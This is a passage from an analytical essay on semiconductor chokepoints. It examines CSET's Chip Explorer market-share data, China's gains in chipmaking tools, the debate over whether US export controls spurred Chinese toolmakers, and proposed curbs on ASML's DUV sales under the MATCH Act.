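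Grouping firms by country can never lower the index. If two firms with shares a and b have the same nationality, their country contributes (a + b)², which is 2ab more than the a² + b² they contribute separately. For high-bandwidth memory, Akimitsu's score fits shares of about 57%, 22% and 21% for the three suppliers, two of which, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Counting by country raises the score from 4,174 to roughly 6,700. The score for advanced packaging hardly changes, because TSMC alone already has a 90% share.

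The firm measure is better for questions about prices, mergers and accidents, and the country measure is better for export controls. A Chinese chip designer that falls out with one EDA vendor can try another. But in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Bureau told EDA companies that they would need licences to sell to China, so competition among them no longer helped Chinese customers. The Bureau dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. China could bargain with this chokepoint because it processes 90% of the world's rare earths.

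Akimitsu credits CSET and the 2021 study for data on lithography and logic fabrication but does not name the Explorer in that credit, so the paper belongs with the work that cites the study.

### The parts of an AI chip beyond logic

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, two of the markets in the table above, are easy to miss in a map of logic chips, but AI processors need both. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into a working unit. Memory falls outside the Explorer's declared subject, and the 2021 study's table has no separate row for either input.

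Packaging, like fabrication, is too broad a category for identifying chokepoints. A customer who loses a supplier of ordinary packaging can find another, but TSMC's 90% share of the advanced packaging that AI processors need leaves very little choice.

US controls already moved in this direction in 2024, when the Bureau restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory and to the tools for advanced packaging. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts see the memory as a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and China reportedly pressed Washington in 2025 to relax the memory restriction. Advanced packaging can also weaken other controls, because it may let a manufacturer combine several older chips to approach the performance of one it isn't allowed to buy.

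## The July 2025 update and the rise of Chinese toolmakers

On 14 July 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory updated most of the Explorer's data from 2019 values to 2024 values, according to its change log. It also added market shares for individual companies, revised its categories of inputs and updated which countries it assigns companies to.

CSET also replaced its main source, the 2021 study, with the May 2025 edition of a commercial database of chipmaking equipment from the research firm TechInsights. Toolmakers report their revenues to TechInsights, which supplements these figures with public information and modelling. CSET then calculates market shares from the revenue data.

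The July 2025 update left some inputs with figures from 2019 or 2022. ETO plans to refresh the data periodically, but as of January 2026 its change log had no later entries.

The Explorer still shows only one year at a time. Comparing the old version with the new one mixes two sources and two sets of categories. CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), by the analysts Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, avoids this by comparing 2019 and 2024 using TechInsights' data for both years.

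### Where China gained

Among the main types of fabrication tool, China gained most in the polishing machines for chemical mechanical planarization (CMP), where its share rose by eight percentage points. It gained six points each in etch-and-clean and deposition tools, and almost nothing in lithography. Some narrower categories moved much further:

| Type of tool | Change in China's share, 2019–2024 | Largest share in 2024 | Main Chinese-owned suppliers |
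|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | +8 points | US, 60% | Hwatsing |
| Dry etch | +9 points | US, 59% | NAURA, AMEC |
| Dry stripping | +17 points | China and Japan, 35% each | Mattson, NAURA |
| Deposition | +6 points | US, 61% | NAURA, Piotech, AMEC |
| Lithography | About 0 | Netherlands, 79% | SMEE |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | +4 points | US, 65% | NAURA, AMEC |
| Linear and discrete test | +24 points | China, 69% | Hangzhou Changchuan, AccoTEST |

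CSET rounds its figures, so they don't always add up. China's share of deposition tools rose by about 5.5 points, roughly what Japan lost, but the rounded shares of 2% and 7% show a gain of five.

China's 69% share of the market for linear and discrete test tools has little to do with AI, because these machines test analogue chips and single transistors. Test tools are also generally easier to develop than fabrication tools. China's position in deposition is more mixed. NAURA's share of the market for physical vapour deposition, a common way to coat wafers, rose from 1% to 10%, but US firms still hold 86%. China has less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips need.

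China's gain in dry etching is significant because advanced fabs rely on dry etching more than on wet etching, which uses liquid chemicals. China's share rose to 11%, while every other country's fell. The market was worth about $18.5 billion in 2024, so China's share comes to roughly $2 billion, split about evenly between NAURA and AMEC.

Comparing only 2019 and 2024 can be misleading, as the CMP figures show. China had 1.5% of that market in 2022 and almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it Hwatsing's. That one-year rise is larger than the gain from 2019 to 2024, so China's share must have fallen between 2019 and 2022, in 2024, or both.

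In lithography, the Netherlands had a 79% share and Japan had 17%. The Dutch share had grown by 11 points, mostly taken from Japan. Even in i-line machines, an old type that prints older chips, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) had reached only 4%.

### Is Mattson Chinese?

China's 35% share of the market for dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist, depends on counting Mattson Technology as Chinese, as CSET does. Mattson has its headquarters in the United States, but Beijing E-Town, a Chinese state investor, bought it in 2016. CSET names Mattson as the market's largest supplier. NAURA, which entered the market in 2024, already had 7%, so Mattson had at most about 28%, which is probably still most of China's share.

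The older version of the Explorer seems to have counted Mattson as American. Lin listed it among the US suppliers of rapid thermal processing tools, one of the lesser-known American chokepoints she identified, although a Chinese state investor already owned the company. If ETO now also applies its ultimate-parent rule to Mattson in rapid thermal processing, the American share of that market will have fallen by Mattson's share.

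However, the 17-point gain in dry stripping did not come from relabelling Mattson as Chinese. China's share was already about 18% in 2019, before NAURA had entered the market. That is hard to explain unless CSET counted Mattson as Chinese in both years.

Either label can be right, depending on the question. Mattson's profits belong to its Chinese owner, but the US government can restrict what Mattson ships from the United States. Someone who wants to know what toolmakers in China can build for themselves would leave out most of Mattson's sales. The sums involved are small, since the whole dry stripping market was worth about $300 million in 2024, less than 2% of the market for dry etch tools.

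### Machines that nobody sells

CSET calls market share a lagging indicator and advises against using it to judge what a particular company can do. A tool earns revenue only once it works well enough to sell, which may be years after engineers build the first one. The data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use.

Huawei may be the most important omission. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, notes that the company has set up equipment subsidiaries and makes tools for a secret network of chip factories. None of these tools would appear in the market data. Huawei also filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022.

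In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The project had recruited former engineers from Western companies. According to Asia Times' summary of the report, the team completed the machine in early 2025. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government wants chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved.

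If the report is right, the prototype already existed when ETO published the new data, which show no EUV sales by Chinese firms. The data are correct, since nobody had sold such a machine, but neither they nor the prototype are a good guide to how long ASML's monopoly will last. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to turn EUV into a commercial technology, according to IAPS, and ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's best machines.

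China may be closer in DUV. Reuters, citing a source, reported in 2026 that China had started production of its own immersion DUV machines. If Chinese fabs buy them in any number, the sales should eventually appear in TechInsights' figures, but the 2024 data are too old to include them.

### Did export controls help China's toolmakers?

Feldgoise and Dohmen attribute some of China's gains to the export controls. Chinese fabs that could no longer buy advanced foreign tools had more reason to buy domestic ones and to help develop them. Analysts disagree about how much this mattered, even within the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

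In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich side with the commenters who had objected to the 2022 rule. They argue that American controls "turbocharged" China's effort to replace American tools with domestic or other foreign ones, and that the lost sales leave US firms with less to spend on research. They therefore want the United States to limit further unilateral controls and give allies incentives to adopt joint ones. Applied Materials, which competes with Hwatsing in CMP and would profit from looser rules, helped pay for the study, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to reject it.

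Allen, whose paper had funding from the RAND Corporation, replies that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap already called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90–32 nm process equipment by 2020 and to make EUV machines by 2030. NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the October 2022 rule.

He also points out that the United States put no controls on machines for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates that business. For chips, he cites a 2024 Bernstein Research review, which found that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. He thinks a technology's complexity predicts China's progress better than the presence of controls does.

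Allen concedes part of the opposing case, which is that the United States alarmed China's leaders and companies when it cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC put more than 800 people, some of them from its suppliers, to work on removing American technology, although no significant US controls yet applied to it. Allen argues that wanting domestic tools didn't mean China could make them, and that the later controls also deprived Chinese toolmakers of American parts and expertise. He is right about that, but YMTC acted because it had seen what happened to ZTE, so its campaign was still a response to US policy.

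CSET's figures partly support both accounts. Hwatsing's origins fit Allen's, since Tsinghua University's holding company and the Tianjin city government founded it in 2013, building on research that began in 2000. But the timing of its growth is more consistent with Reinsch's account, because its market share leapt in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 controls. Piotech also won nearly all of its share of chemical vapour deposition tools in the last two years of the data.

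There is another possible reason for these late gains: Chinese fabs were buying more tools of every kind. If Chinese toolmakers sell almost only at home, then approximately

Chinese firms' worldwide share = China's share of world purchases × Chinese firms' share of purchases in China

Allen puts Chinese toolmakers' market share at 3.2% worldwide in 2023 and 9.6% within China, which would mean that China bought about a third of the world's tools. If Chinese firms kept supplying 10% of their home market while China's purchases grew from 25% to 40% of the world total, their worldwide share would rise from 2.5% to 4%, even though Chinese fabs would be just as dependent on foreign tools as before.

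China's purchases did grow in these years. Allen thinks that fabs bought foreign machines early because they expected tighter controls, and in 2024 executives at ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, said that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. The Explorer has no data on where companies sell their tools, so a user cannot tell how much of Chinese toolmakers' gains came from a growing Chinese market and how much from replacing foreign suppliers there. The dispute at CSIS is about the replacement of foreign suppliers. Even direct estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market differ, with one at 9.6% and Bernstein's at 15%.

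Comparing types of tool does not settle the dispute either. China is weakest in lithography and atomic layer deposition, which could mean that controls work or that these machines are especially hard to build. Governments tend to control the hardest machines, so both explanations predict much the same figures.

The worldwide shares are still good evidence against exaggerated claims. The US share of deposition tools hardly changed between 2019 and 2024, so the export controls had not ended American firms' lead in that market. The controls also had not stopped Chinese firms from growing.

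The controls also led US toolmakers to supply more of their Chinese sales from outside the United States, a shift that counts by headquarters don't show. The three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales in China were 1.6 times the value of equipment exports from the United States to China in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Allen's industry sources told him that much of the shift began as a legal way around rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. Applied Materials and KLA are expanding factories in Singapore, and Lam Research has built its largest factory in Malaysia.

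### The fight over DUV machines

Reinsch and Allen both prefer controls that allies share. The largest remaining gap is in immersion DUV machines, which only Dutch and Japanese firms have sold commercially on any scale. McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that Chinese customers bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, or 70% of the total, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Dutch rules still allowed sales of some models, and allied companies kept servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs that US firms had withdrawn from.

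McGuire wants the United States to ban DUV sales to all of China, because companies named in a narrower ban could buy through affiliates. He would enforce the ban abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Allies would be exempt once their own controls matched those of the United States.

A fab can make advanced chips with these older machines by multi-patterning, which means exposing the same layer two, three or four times to print finer details than one exposure allows. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, reports that in 2022 SMIC, China's leading foundry, sold 7 nm chips made this way. SMIC is now developing a 5 nm process. Estimates put its cost at 40–50% above TSMC's and the share of working chips as low as 20%.

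Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that one immersion machine could make at most 2.4 million wafer exposures a year, so the 90 machines bought in 2024 could make about 216 million. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. Even at 160 exposures per wafer, these machines could process 1.35 million wafers a year if they never stopped. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves estimate several million. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer. If only ten dies per wafer worked, that would take 160,000 wafers.

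By this calculation, China already owns more than enough machines for Huawei to meet its target, so a ban on new sales would come too late to stop it. Memory and packaging may limit Huawei before lithography machines do. Restrictions on servicing could work faster than a sales ban, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it on site. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend such restrictions, along with a presumption against any sale of advanced lithography machines to China and controls based on what a machine can do instead of what the buyer says it is for. They accept that this would cost ASML revenue, strain relations with the Netherlands and probably provoke Chinese retaliation.

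Members of Congress introduced a similar plan in April 2026 as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that it would write into law controls on chipmaking tools that each administration has until now been able to change. According to its sponsors' summary, published by the Senate Democrats, the Commerce Department would have to identify "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot produce themselves, such as immersion DUV machines. Allies would have 150 days to align their rules. If they made no progress, the department would apply American controls to their companies' tools.

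The sponsors' definition depends on what China can make, and sales figures are a poor measure of that. If China has begun to produce immersion machines, officials will have to decide whether a few early models count, and the Explorer's 2024 market shares will not help them decide.

The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes the foreign ministry as calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued, much as Reinsch and colleagues do, that lost sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious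 interest in making this argument, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

The bill is now close to passing. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the plan needed. Negotiators had softened the servicing provision so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. Chinese fabs can keep buying the DUV models that Dutch rules allow until Congress passes the bill and its deadlines expire.
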